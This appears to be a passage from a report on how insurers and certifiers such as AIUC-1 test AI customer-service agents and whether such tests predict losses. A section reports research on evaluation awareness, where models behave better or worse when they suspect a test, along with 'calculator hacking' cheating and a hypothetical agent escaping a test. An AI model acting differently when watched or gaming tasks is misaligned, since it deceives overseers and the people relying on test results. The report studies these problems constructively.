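|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Detect attempts to manipulate the agent |
| Safety | 12 | Block harmful or off-topic answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented answers and unauthorized refunds |
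| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves changes to the agent |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use in cyberattacks or for weapons of mass destruction |

Each requirement has one or more controls, which are specific things for the company to do. In *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, Limebear counts 130 controls, half of them mandatory, and says the full list depends on what the agent can do. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate and helps write the requirements for voice agents.

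Most of the requirements are control-based. Six require outside testing at least every three months. The testers look for weaknesses that attackers could exploit, harmful answers, off-topic answers, invented answers, unauthorized actions such as improper refunds, and any other serious risks the company has identified.

Some safeguards that an insurer would value are optional, including monitoring the agent's answers in real use, flagging risky ones for human review, and having a person approve sensitive actions. A certified travel company could therefore let its agent issue refunds without human approval, and nobody would have to sample the agent's real conversations for false promises.

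Trout and colleagues say that a company must reach certain benchmarks in standardized tests to be certified, but the published requirements and controls contain no such benchmarks. Under the requirement on invented answers, the company must appoint qualified outside testers, have them test every quarter, and record the results and any repairs. The requirement sets no limit on how many invented answers are acceptable. It also calls for the scope and methods to follow the company's own list of risks, so two companies could take different tests.

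AIUC may use common scenarios and pass marks that it doesn't publish. Limebear says the tests produce "quantified pass/fail rates" for each kind of risk. But in its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC gives the example of a financial firm whose agent might attempt an unauthorized refund. The test report records the criteria for passing, and the firm decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If certification works the same way, the pass mark could differ between companies.

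The tests also seem closer to red teaming than to performance evaluation. Schellman, the first firm to audit companies against AIUC-1, describes thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, and the standard's published text doesn't require test conversations to resemble ordinary ones. An insurer therefore couldn't use the results to estimate how often the agent will fail with ordinary customers.

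### Auditors, certificates and revisions

According to Limebear, certification usually takes four to eight weeks. The company and AIUC agree on which agent to certify, the company fixes any obvious gaps, and AIUC then attacks the live system. An auditor reviews the test results along with the company's policies and records. The accounting firm Sensiba tells its clients that the audit report then goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate.

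AIUC accredits the auditors for AIUC-1 itself, makes the final certification decision, and also sells insurance to the businesses it certifies. Sensiba received full accreditation in November 2026, and the British standards company BSI also offers the certification. Under ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, separate accreditation bodies oversee the certifiers. *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from the Indian accreditation body NABCB, requires each certifier to take responsibility for its own decisions.

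Companies can fix the vulnerabilities testers find before they get the certificate. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, published by the maker of a customer service agent, describes the result of testing as finding and reducing vulnerabilities. This should make agents safer, but it makes the results harder to use in pricing. If the testers find eight ways to obtain an improper refund and the company blocks all eight, the agent will get a perfect score when retested on the same scenarios, but that score won't show how many similar tricks the testers missed.

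Most of the companies known to hold the certificate sell software or professional services. Besides ElevenLabs and Fin, they include Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, the accounting firm KPMG, and the financial software company BlackLine, whose certification Bramwell (2026) reported in November in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*. An exception is Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website that built its agent on ElevenLabs' platform. Limebear says that the platform meets up to 75% of the requirements in advance, and that Immobiliare.it needed less than two hours of engineering time to set up the tests. That makes certification easy for small companies, but many certified agents may share the same safeguards, and a flaw in one of those safeguards could cause correlated losses.

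A software provider's certificate can't by itself show that a customer's particular use is properly configured and controlled, as AIUC told the Financial Stability Board. An insurer covering the travel company would therefore want the company's own agent tested with its actual instructions and refund limits.

AIUC revises the standard every quarter and publishes a list of changes. Trout and colleagues expect about five years between versions of ISO 42001. Frequent revision is sensible for a technology that changes this fast, but it makes certificates harder to compare, because a company certified in January and another in October may have met different requirements.

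Even quarterly tests can miss a change in the agent. AIUC-1 requires companies to decide which changes need formal approval, and its examples include a different model, a major rewrite of the agent's instructions and a 10% change in test performance. A 10% threshold is too loose for a refund agent. If the agent's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 95%, the change would be under 10%, but wrong answers would rise from 10 to 500 per 10,000.

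### What outsiders can see

The requirements are public, but the published text omits the test scenarios and the scoring rules. Results are also scarce. ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, but doesn't say how many they failed. If the tests were spread evenly, each category had about 417. By the rule of three, even a perfect score in one category would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 7 in 1,000 under the test conditions.

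The certified company receives the full results in its audit report, so an insurer can ask for them. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, advises customers in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* to request the latest quarterly retest too, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The company decides what counts as one and which to certify, and a vague audit report may not cover the agent that customers use.

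Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because companies could tune their agents to pass published scenarios, and attackers could learn from the scenarios too. One AIUC-1 control recommends that companies limit public disclosure of performance metrics to avoid helping attackers. But publishing a failure rate for each category would probably reveal little to an attacker, and it would let insurers compare applicants without obtaining every report.

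### One refund agent, four standards

Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three alternatives. ISO 42001 certifies how a company manages AI. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US measurement agency NIST, is free, voluntary guidance and offers no certificate. STAR for AI, from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, focuses mainly on cybersecurity.

The table shows how each standard would treat a refund agent that sometimes invents answers. It draws on Trout and colleagues' comparison and the published text of AIUC-1.

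| Standard | What it asks | What someone must measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Does the agent have safeguards such as fact-checking and citations? Is there a plan for costly errors? | Invented answers and unauthorized actions, every three months | The acceptable failure rate, and how often the agent fails in real use |
| ISO 42001 | Has the company defined and documented how it checks that its AI works? | Whatever the company's own procedure says | Whether to test for invented answers at all |
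| NIST framework | Has the company considered false answers as a risk? | Nothing, though NIST recommends measuring them | Whether the company followed the advice |
| STAR for AI | Does the company check the agent's outputs? | Reliability, by a method the company chooses | How to prevent invented answers, and how many are too many |

AIUC staff helped write this comparison. Their co-authors checked it for accuracy and fairness but take no position on the merits of AIUC-1. The comparison does describe AIUC-1 as more rigid and burdensome than the other standards, with requirements that keep changing.

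Its most favorable claim is that only AIUC-1 is performance-based. It says ISO 42001 and STAR for AI require reliability testing but set no benchmarks. Judging by the published text, the same is true of AIUC-1. The real difference is that AIUC-1 requires outside testers to check for invented answers every quarter, while ISO 42001 never mentions them. Even without a public pass mark, this testing is a substantial advantage for an insurer worried about false promises.

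The Cloud Security Alliance's own documents support the comparison's description of STAR for AI. *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers* tells companies to set their own requirements for testing and performance monitoring. *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* tells auditors to verify the evidence from independent assessments, including performance tests, and to check that significant changes lead to new assessments. Two agents could both produce such evidence even if one made 6 false promises in 10,000 conversations and the other made 60.

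Zeltser, who doesn't work for AIUC, also says ISO 42001 covers the management system rather than the agent's behavior. He recommends that buyers look for both certificates.

NIST is also piloting tests that would suit insurers better. One method is field testing, in which people use an AI application in realistic settings (NIST, 2025). This is closer to a performance evaluation than to red teaming. But the pilot is research and doesn't give companies a certificate they could show an insurer.

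### Several standards and no changes from claims

Insurers aren't converging on one standard. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers reward "any robust standard" for AI agents. AIUC gave the Financial Stability Board similar advice, saying financial firms should be free to use equivalent methods. It warned that relying on a few assessors or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". A blind spot in one widely used test would affect every company that had passed it, so an insurer has some reason to accept several tests.

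Companies are collecting certifications. Fieldguide added AIUC-1 to its ISO 42001 certification and its SOC 2 report, in which an auditor assesses a company's general controls over its services and data. Lagonsin's *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Alliance began letting companies display AIUC-1 certification in its public registry, which already accepted ISO 42001. In October AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' institute that governs SOC 2, announced a joint certification that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

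Most of these moves come from accountants, security groups and software companies. They could still make AIUC-1 common, much as retailers and electrical inspectors helped spread the UL label. Software companies have a strong reason to get certified if their customers ask for it, whether or not insurers do.

Courts may push insurers toward the NIST framework instead. Trout and colleagues expect American judges to look to it when deciding whether a company was careful enough, because judges already prefer NIST's cybersecurity guidance to ISO 27001. The researchers therefore want insurers to choose standards that match the framework, as AIUC-1 and STAR for AI both do.

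There is no public example of an insurance claim changing a requirement in any of the four standards. AIUC bases its test scenarios on real incidents, but those needn't have led to claims. The July 2026 text lists two retired requirements, both of which AIUC had merged into others earlier in the year. A clear example would be surprising this soon, since AIUC has sold liability policies for only a short time. Good evidence would be, for instance, a notice that AIUC had made human approval of large refunds mandatory after a dozen claims.

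### The model behind the agent

All four standards can help an insurer examine the travel company, but they help much less with the model its agent runs on. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that AIUC-1 has no controls for upstream model providers. The standard requires the travel company to check its provider's data handling, privacy, security and legal compliance, but not how often the model invents answers.

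For cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, AIUC-1 calls for the results of the model developer's own tests. The text doesn't specify what results are good enough or require anyone to repeat the tests. STAR for AI covers more of the supply chain, but mostly for cybersecurity.

AIUC argues, correctly, that a test of the model alone can't show whether a company has set up its agent properly, because the same model could run a refund agent with a $500 cap or one with no cap at all. But testing only the agents is a slow way to catch a fault in the model. If a provider's update caused the model to make false promises more often, each certified company might not find out until its next quarterly test. By then, an insurer with 200 customers using that model could have claims from many of them.

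## When insurer-required testing is meaningful and when it is superficial

A test that insurers require is meaningful if companies that do well on it later cause fewer or smaller losses than companies that do badly. A test can be strict, expensive and widely used without meeting that standard. Insurers, certifiers and the companies taking the test often have reasons to prefer an easier test, and AI models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

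### Insurers as private regulators

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the case for insurers as safety regulators in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they give two reasons why an insurer would want careful customers. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer saves money on every accident the customer avoids. And an insurer that finds a cheap safeguard can require it, cut premiums by more than the safeguard costs, and win customers from its rivals.

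They also think insurers often know more than their customers about what prevents losses. A company knows whether it has sprinklers, but perhaps not how much they reduce fire losses. Insurers can also encourage precautions that mostly help other people. A hidden Lojack tracker discourages thieves from stealing cars in general, so each owner has too little reason to buy one. Insurers often take 20% off the premium of owners who do. An AI insurer would have a similar reason to reward a customer for reporting a fault in a model that its other customers also use.

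Most of their evidence consists of examples such as inspections, discounts and crash tests, which show that insurers try to reduce losses but not how much they succeed. They also mention some direct evidence from workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees injured at work. Insurers adjust an employer's premium to its own claims record, and this has improved safety, especially at larger firms. A small firm probably has too few claims for its record to change its premium much.

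Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two critics whom Trout cites, replied in 2022 that insurers mostly limit harm that insurance causes. Suppose the travel company has no insurance, checks its agent's conversations every week, and causes customers $20,000 of harm a year. Once insured, it stops checking, and the harm rises to $30,000. The insurer then requires a monthly check, and the harm falls to $25,000. The requirement prevents $5,000 of harm a year, but customers are still worse off than before the company bought insurance.

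Trout agrees that insurance should be compared with no insurance, and looks for conditions in which insurers could reduce the harm to less than $20,000. He begins with why companies were careless before they had insurance. If the travel company has only $300,000 in assets, its owners may ignore the part of a $2 million lawsuit that they could never pay, but an insurer with a $2 million policy limit has to take the full amount into account. Founders may also be overconfident, or expect the government to rescue them after a disaster. The worse these problems are, the more an insurer could improve on them.

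According to Trout, whether an insurer actually reduces harm depends on the policyholder, the risk, the type of insurer and the structure of the market. He sees the most potential in catastrophic accidents that harm bystanders. An AI agent that handles refunds is a poor candidate by comparison, because the losses are small and a misled customer can book elsewhere next time. An insurer might still need a good test of refund agents to set its prices, even if the test did little to reduce harm.

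### When an insurer prefers a cheap signal

Suppose a realistic test of an AI agent costs $10,000. A company would take it voluntarily only if passing saved more than the test costs. An insurer can't afford a discount larger than the difference in expected losses. The table shows the largest discount an insurer could give under two assumptions about how well the test predicts losses.

| Average expected loss per customer | If companies that pass have 50% lower losses | If they have 10% lower losses |
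|---|---|---|
| $4,000 (a small shop) | $2,000 | $400 |
| $24,000 (the travel company) | $12,000 | $2,400 |
| $240,000 (a large bank) | $120,000 | $24,000 |

The bank should take the test in either case, and the shop shouldn't take it at all. Whether the travel company should take it depends on which column is right, and an insurer with no claims data doesn't know. A cautious insurer would assume the smaller difference and offer at most $2,400. The travel company would then decline the test, and the insurer would never collect the data that might have justified a larger discount.

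A questionnaire that costs $500 to complete and check could be a better buy, even though it is a much weaker signal than the test. If companies with good answers had losses only 5% below average, the insurer could still take $1,200 off the travel company's premium.

The insurer can also reduce its exposure. If it lowers the policy limit from $2 million to $100,000, its expected loss might fall from $24,000 to $8,000. A test that halved losses would then be worth at most $4,000 to the insurer, and it would be worth nothing if the policy excluded AI losses. Testing requirements should therefore be most serious where insurers sell high limits and explicitly cover AI, and quite superficial where they sell small add-ons to existing policies.

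Competition can make requirements stricter or looser. Ben-Shahar and Logue expect customers to accept costly requirements in return for lower premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect brokers and customers to press AI insurers for light, unobtrusive assessments, as they did in cyber insurance. Which happens depends largely on whether an insurer can show how much money a requirement saves, because it can then offer a discount that makes up for the inconvenience. Without that discount, customers see only the inconvenience and prefer a rival with a shorter form.

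Insurers also have less reason to invest in making a customer's agent safer if the customer may switch insurers. Suppose an insurer spends $10,000 finding and fixing faults in a customer's agent, and this reduces claims by $4,000 a year for four years. The insurer would make a profit of $6,000 if every such customer stayed. If a third of them leave each year, its expected saving is only about $9,600, so it loses money even though the total reduction in claims is greater than the cost of the work.

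Insurers save money when claims fall, even if harm doesn't. Schwarcz and Wolff worry that AI insurers will require "symbolic safeguards" that mainly protect the companies they insure against lawsuits and regulators. For example, the travel company could add a clause to its terms saying that its agent's promises aren't binding. If the agent misleads 100 customers at a cost of $400 each, and 90 of them don't claim because of the clause, the insurer's claims fall by 90%. The clause would look like an excellent safeguard from claims data alone, even though the harm is still $40,000.

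### Who pays the certifier

An insurer that relies on a certificate lets a certifier with different incentives judge the risk. The company that wants the certificate usually pays for it. If the certificate is wrong, the company's customers and its insurer bear most of the losses, while the certifier suffers mainly if enough people notice to damage its reputation.

Website privacy seals show how badly this can turn out. In the 2000s, websites displayed seals from organizations such as TRUSTe to reassure visitors about their privacy practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with seals deserved more trust than sites without them. He reasoned that a seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are. Untrustworthy sites have a lot to gain from looking respectable,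 so a lax certifier's seals could easily fail this condition.

Edelman identified untrustworthy sites using data from SiteAdvisor, which tested websites automatically. Its software gave a new email address to every form it found and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs each site offered on separate virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. One site that promised free gifts and had a TRUSTe seal generated 485 emails a week.

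Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* found that, in a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The difference remained among complex commercial sites. An insurer that gave a discount for the seal would have rewarded a riskier group of sites, even though about 95% of them were trustworthy.

Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, so he had an interest in its data looking good. SiteAdvisor also didn't measure quite what TRUSTe certified. A site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, so the comparison is a little unfair to TRUSTe. But visitors probably didn't know the rules and took the seal as a general sign of honesty. Customers could similarly take an AI certificate to mean that an agent rarely makes false promises, even if the standard doesn't limit them.

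TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Both statements could be true without contradicting Edelman. Suppose 1,000 sites apply and 100 of them are untrustworthy, a high share because their operators are keener to have a seal. TRUSTe rejects 120 sites, including half of the untrustworthy ones. Of the 880 that pass, 50 (5.7%) are untrustworthy, still more than twice the rate among other sites.

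Enforcement after certification was also weak. Edelman cites a report that TRUSTe had revoked only two seals in ten years. According to TRUSTe's own records, it had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any site to make a change because of them. A rival seal from BBBOnline had somewhat stricter requirements, and Edelman found it a positive sign, though of limited value.

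A certificate can be meaningful even when the companies being certified pay for it. Underwriters Laboratories depended on manufacturers' fees but rejected many of their products, perhaps because fire insurers reviewed its findings and would have had to cover losses from its mistakes.

AI insurers could create similar pressure by choosing the testers themselves and adding the cost to the premium. They could also have a second tester repeat a random 5% of the tests, or make the certifier pay a small share of the claims against agents it has approved. If certifiers had to pay 5% of the invented insurer's $4.8 million in claims, they would owe $240,000 a year, enough to make lax testing expensive.

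Edelman's result applies most directly when companies choose whether to get certified, for example to earn a discount. If an insurer required the certificate from every applicant, the worst companies would no longer be more likely than others to seek it, though the test could still be too easy.

### How a company can pass without being safer

Suppose an insurer requires the travel company's agent to complete 5,000 test conversations without making a false promise. An agent that makes one in 6 of every 10,000 conversations has about a 5% chance of passing. But if the company runs the test ten times and submits only the best result, the chance that it can submit a pass is about 40%. To prevent this, the insurer can require the company to register each test before it begins and have the tester report every result directly to the insurer.

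The company could also test a more cautious agent than the one it plans to use. The tested version might refer every refund above $50 to an employee, while the public version approves refunds of up to $5,000. With the company's permission, the insurer can send test customers to the live website at unannounced times. If they receive promises that the tested agent would never have made, the company needs to explain the difference.

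If the test scenarios stay the same, engineers can tune the agent to them, much as carmakers strengthened the side of the car that faced the barrier. The insurer can detect this by writing new scenarios to the same specifications and comparing the results. An agent that fails 2 of 5,000 familiar conversations and 15 of 5,000 new ones has almost certainly improved more on the test than in general. This comparison requires the two sets to be equally difficult, which the insurer can check by running both on an agent that has seen neither.

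The company or its model provider may change the agent after it passes, often for good reasons. The insurer can require notice of changes, record the model's version number, and run a small test every week. These tests would quickly catch a badly broken update but could take weeks to catch a slightly worse one. If the failure rate had jumped to 1 in 100, a test of 500 conversations would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If the rate had risen only to 1 in 1,000, the chance would be about 39% in the first week and 86% after four weeks.

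Written records are harder for insurers to protect. A test report listing 40 false promises could help a customer prove in court that the travel company knew about the problem. As with cyberattack investigations, the company's lawyers may not want the results in writing and may advise against testing at all.

An insurer can estimate how many failures a company's records omit by running its own test conversations. Suppose its testers hold 50 conversations with the live agent, which makes false promises in ten of them. If the company's list of known failures, requested later, includes only four of those ten, the company is probably overlooking or leaving out more than half of its failures. This doesn't prove that anyone is hiding them, but it gives the insurer reason not to accept the company's figures without checking them. The insurer could also require, as a condition of the policy, that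 an outside firm automatically store the agent's logs.

### Models that recognize a test

These checks assume that the agent behaves the same way with a test customer as with a real one. Newer models often suspect they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published findings on December 2, 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a report on the findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

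The 96% comes from a single test and doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of runs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026) on the forum LessWrong, discusses a measure closer to behavior. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test influenced a real choice. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic says very little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

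Chinese models have the same problem. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that these models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. A travel company that switched to a cheaper Chinese model would probably still face the problem.

A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) shows how this could affect a forecast. The models worked on a task with a tempting shortcut, with or without an extra line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior.

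| Model | Took the shortcut, without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

An insurer that saw only the results with the line would conclude that the older model took shortcuts seven to eight times as often as the newer one. Without the line, it took them less than twice as often. No single correction would work for both models, because the rate measured with the line would have to be multiplied by about 1.1 for the older model and 4.9 for the newer one. A correction worked out for last year's model could therefore badly mislead an insurer about this year's. Running more test conversations wouldn't help either, because they would only measure the wrong rate more precisely.

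The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. It used one obvious trap, chosen because it had been especially revealing before. But the result points in the same direction as research described in Hobbhahn's (2025) talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. In that research, a model did more covert harm when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, and less when they increased it.

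However, models don't always behave better in tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar real work. The agents had to respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation moved the results substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose moved them substantially in the other.

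This may explain part of the apparent disagreement with peralice, whose extra line mentioned both a test and its purpose. It also means an insurer can't assume that test scores always overstate how well an agent behaves. The refund agent may grant refunds too freely if it guesses that a test is about politeness, or refuse customers who deserve refunds if it guesses that the test is about fraud. Either way, the insurer learns how the agent behaves when it misunderstands the task.

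Evaluation awareness probably matters less for honest mistakes than for deliberate shortcuts. An agent that doesn't know the company's refund policy will get it wrong even if it is trying to impress a tester. To check whether the test results hold in real use, the insurer can review a random sample of the agent's real conversations and compare the failure rate with the one from the test. It would have to repeat the comparison whenever the model changed.

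A more direct solution is to build the test from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. They take conversations between users and an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies. The new model showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often as in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. The travel company could do the same with last month's customer conversations, although its agent would need a realistic copy of the booking system to query.

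### Comparing scores with later claims

To find out whether a test is meaningful, insurers have to compare scores with what happens afterwards. A good study would work like this:

1. Several insurers choose one kind of system, such as customer service agents that can issue refunds. They give every applicant's live agent the same test before coverage starts.
2. A research group turns each score into a forecast of claims and keeps it from underwriters and adjusters. Otherwise the scores could affect the price, the deductible or the handling of claims.
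3. The insurers cover companies across the whole range of scores, including some that did badly.
4. For a year, they record every claim and its cost, the number of conversations, and each change of model. They also review a random sample of real conversations for failures that nobody reported.
5. The researchers compare claims per million conversations among companies with high and low scores, and check the totals against the forecasts.

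Insurers may be most reluctant to cover companies that score badly on safety tests. But if they refused every company that scored below 90%, they would never learn whether companies scoring 80% cause more losses. To limit the cost of finding out, they could cover a random selection of low scorers with low policy limits. When comparing losses, they could count each company's claims only up to the same limit.

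The score also has to improve on the predictions insurers can already make. Large companies and those in certain industries may have more claims regardless of their test results, so the researchers should first forecast claims from size, industry, past claims and the ordinary questionnaire. If adding the test score doesn't make that forecast more accurate, insurers are paying for information they already had.

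A test score may predict claims even if improving the score wouldn't reduce them. Careful companies may score well but have fewer claims for other reasons, such as lower refund limits. An insurer that wants to know whether testing reduces losses could randomly choose half of the applicants to take the test and get the results at the start, and test the others a year later. Fewer claims in the first group would suggest that testing itself makes companies safer.

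Differences in reporting could mislead the researchers too. A company with good logs will notice more failures and may report more claims than a careless competitor, which would make a good test look useless. A company whose terms discourage claims would look safer than it is. The reviewed sample of real conversations helps with both problems because it measures failures directly. If one faulty model update causes 30 claims, the researchers should count them as a single event, or the result will mostly reflect which companies used that model.

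The study could need much less data than pricing does, because it only has to show a difference between two groups. Suppose the better-scoring half of the companies has 5 claims a year per 100 policies and the other half has 11, for an average of 8. With about 700 companies, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Four insurers with 200 customers each, like the invented one, would be enough. If claims averaged only 1 per 100 policies, with the same relative difference, the study would need about 5,600 companies. It would need more companies in either case if some claims had a common cause.

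Insurers have compared ratings or questionnaire answers with later losses for houses, cars and computer security. As of May 2026, outsiders couldn't make that comparison for AI agents because no seller of AI coverage had published the claims records.

Williams and colleagues ran a similar study and got a different result. They forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, such as producing banned content or deceiving users about the tools it had used. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the results from real use, although they had updated their method after the model's release. Across this model and two earlier ones, the 60 forecasts correlated strongly with the real rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

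For banned content whose frequency had changed by at least half, the simulated conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older evaluations, one of two simpler methods tested for comparison, use prompts selected because they had caused trouble before. They were right in 7 of 13 cases, little better than chance. That is worrying for insurers that rely on red teaming to forecast losses.

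In the other comparison, the simulation was only about as accurate overall as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, and did better mainly where behavior had changed a lot. An AI insurer might likewise find that last year's failure rate is a good forecast until a new model arrives, which is when the insurer most needs the test.

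OpenAI has an interest in these results. They also concern misbehavior rather than claims, so they don't show which failures would cost an insurer money. The biggest error is still a useful warning. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of a kind of cheating they call "calculator hacking", but the real rate was 35.2. They traced most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product. If each case had led to a claim of the same size, an insurer that priced the risk from the forecast would have collected premiums covering about 5% of its claims.

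## Whether insurers can influence frontier AI developers

When a frontier developer fixes a fault in its model, every business that uses the model benefits. A test that changed what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google did could therefore be worth more than thousands of tests of individual refund agents. But these developers need insurers much less than the travel company does.

### What insurance the developers have

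In 2025 OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, obtained with help from the broker Aon. Insurance Journal (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that one source put the figure much lower, and that everyone agreed it fell far short of the possible damages. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said the market lacked "enough capacity" for model providers, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI had by then raised $60 billion from investors, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), so even the higher figure was only 0.5% of that.

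No figure for Anthropic's or Google's insurance cover seems to be public. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, five times OpenAI's reported cover. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that Anthropic paid some of this with its own money. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it warned that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

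Google has the least need for insurance. Trout puts its parent company's net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He also expects Google to meet any simple insurance requirement through a captive, an insurer owned by its only customer.

Developers also buy ordinary professional, general and cyber liability policies. Trout reported in 2025 that brokers expected these policies to pay for most of the kinds of AI losses seen so far, such as those caused by false answers, though the exclusions of January 2026 may have changed that. They almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers therefore probably have some cover for harm from a chatbot's bad advice, but very little for a disaster.

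### Why insurers have little leverage

Trout says that professional liability insurance for technology companies typically costs between 0.3% and 3% of the policy limit. At 3%, OpenAI's $300 million of cover would cost $9 million a year, and a generous 25% discount for good test results would save it $2.25 million. OpenAI projected revenue of $13 billion for 2025, or about $1.5 million an hour. The discount would be worth about an hour and a half of revenue, so OpenAI would hardly delay a new model to earn it.

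An insurer could make a safety test a condition of cover. A developer that objected could go without insurance and set money aside for lawsuits, as OpenAI has considered doing. It could also use a captive, an insurer that it owns, which is unlikely to demand a test the developer doesn't want.

Insurers have some influence over developers because business customers expect their suppliers to be insured. Trout calls general liability and cyber policies practically a prerequisite for selling to large companies. But those customers usually want proof of ordinary cover, which a developer can probably get without letting an insurer test its models.

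Even an insurer with more influence might not ask for tests of the risks that worry safety researchers most. OpenAI's largest known claims in 2025 came from authors and newspapers over copyright, and the family of a teenager who died by suicide was also suing it. An insurer facing those claims would have reason to check whether the model copies protected text and how it responds to users in distress, but it would have no claims involving biological weapons to prompt it to check whether the model helps people make them.

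Insurers might have more success through the developers' customers. If they found that agents built on one provider's model caused more claims, they could charge the businesses using that model more. An extra $3,000 a year for each of 20,000 insured businesses would total $60 million. Some would switch to another model, and the provider would want to do better on the insurers' tests. But if application policies exclude failures of the underlying model, as Trout and colleagues recommend, insurers have little reason to add the surcharge. By excluding these failures, insurers would protect themselves from correlated losses but lose what may be their best way to influence developers.

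### Why liability has to come first

Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes. If a criminal uses a model to plan an attack and a court holds only the criminal responsible, the developer's insurer pays nothing and so has no financial reason to find out how easily the model helps criminals.

The legal standard also affects how demanding the tests become. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. Trout points out that a single insurer covering every developer could save money by keeping normal practice undemanding, since a stricter test at one company would make the others look careless. The insurer would want every developer to pass the usual tests but might resist making them harder.

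Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, prefers strict liability for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless. They could sue only the developer, and the law would cap damages to keep insurance affordable. Trout thinks a cap far above $200 billion would make developers reduce their activity rather than take more care.

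Even strict liability gives a company too little incentive to prevent damage that exceeds what it can pay. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the company can lose only $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $200 million a year. A safeguard that costs $400 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $1 billion of expected harm but save the company only $100 million, so the company would leave it out.

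Insuring the whole $200 billion would solve this in theory, because the safeguard would lower an accurate premium by about $1 billion. But Trout estimates that even the best-insured companies have at most about $20 billion of commercial cover. If the developer had that much on top of its own assets, the safeguard would save it $200 million, which is still only half of the safeguard's cost.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of Trout's co-authors on the insurance blueprint, suggests punishing developers for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), another paper by Trout, describes the idea as punitive damages for harms that tend to go with uninsurable ones. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test and causes $10 million of damage, and a court finds that the escape had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $200 billion disaster. The court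 could add $200 million in punitive damages. This would give the developer a reason to prevent escapes even if none had yet been catastrophic.

Weil's proposal would be difficult to apply because a jury would have to estimate the 1 in 1,000 figure, and small accidents that give useful warning of large ones may be hard to identify. It might also leave insurers out, since California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't let insurers pay punitive damages. The proposal could still make developers test more carefully, but they would do so to protect their own money.

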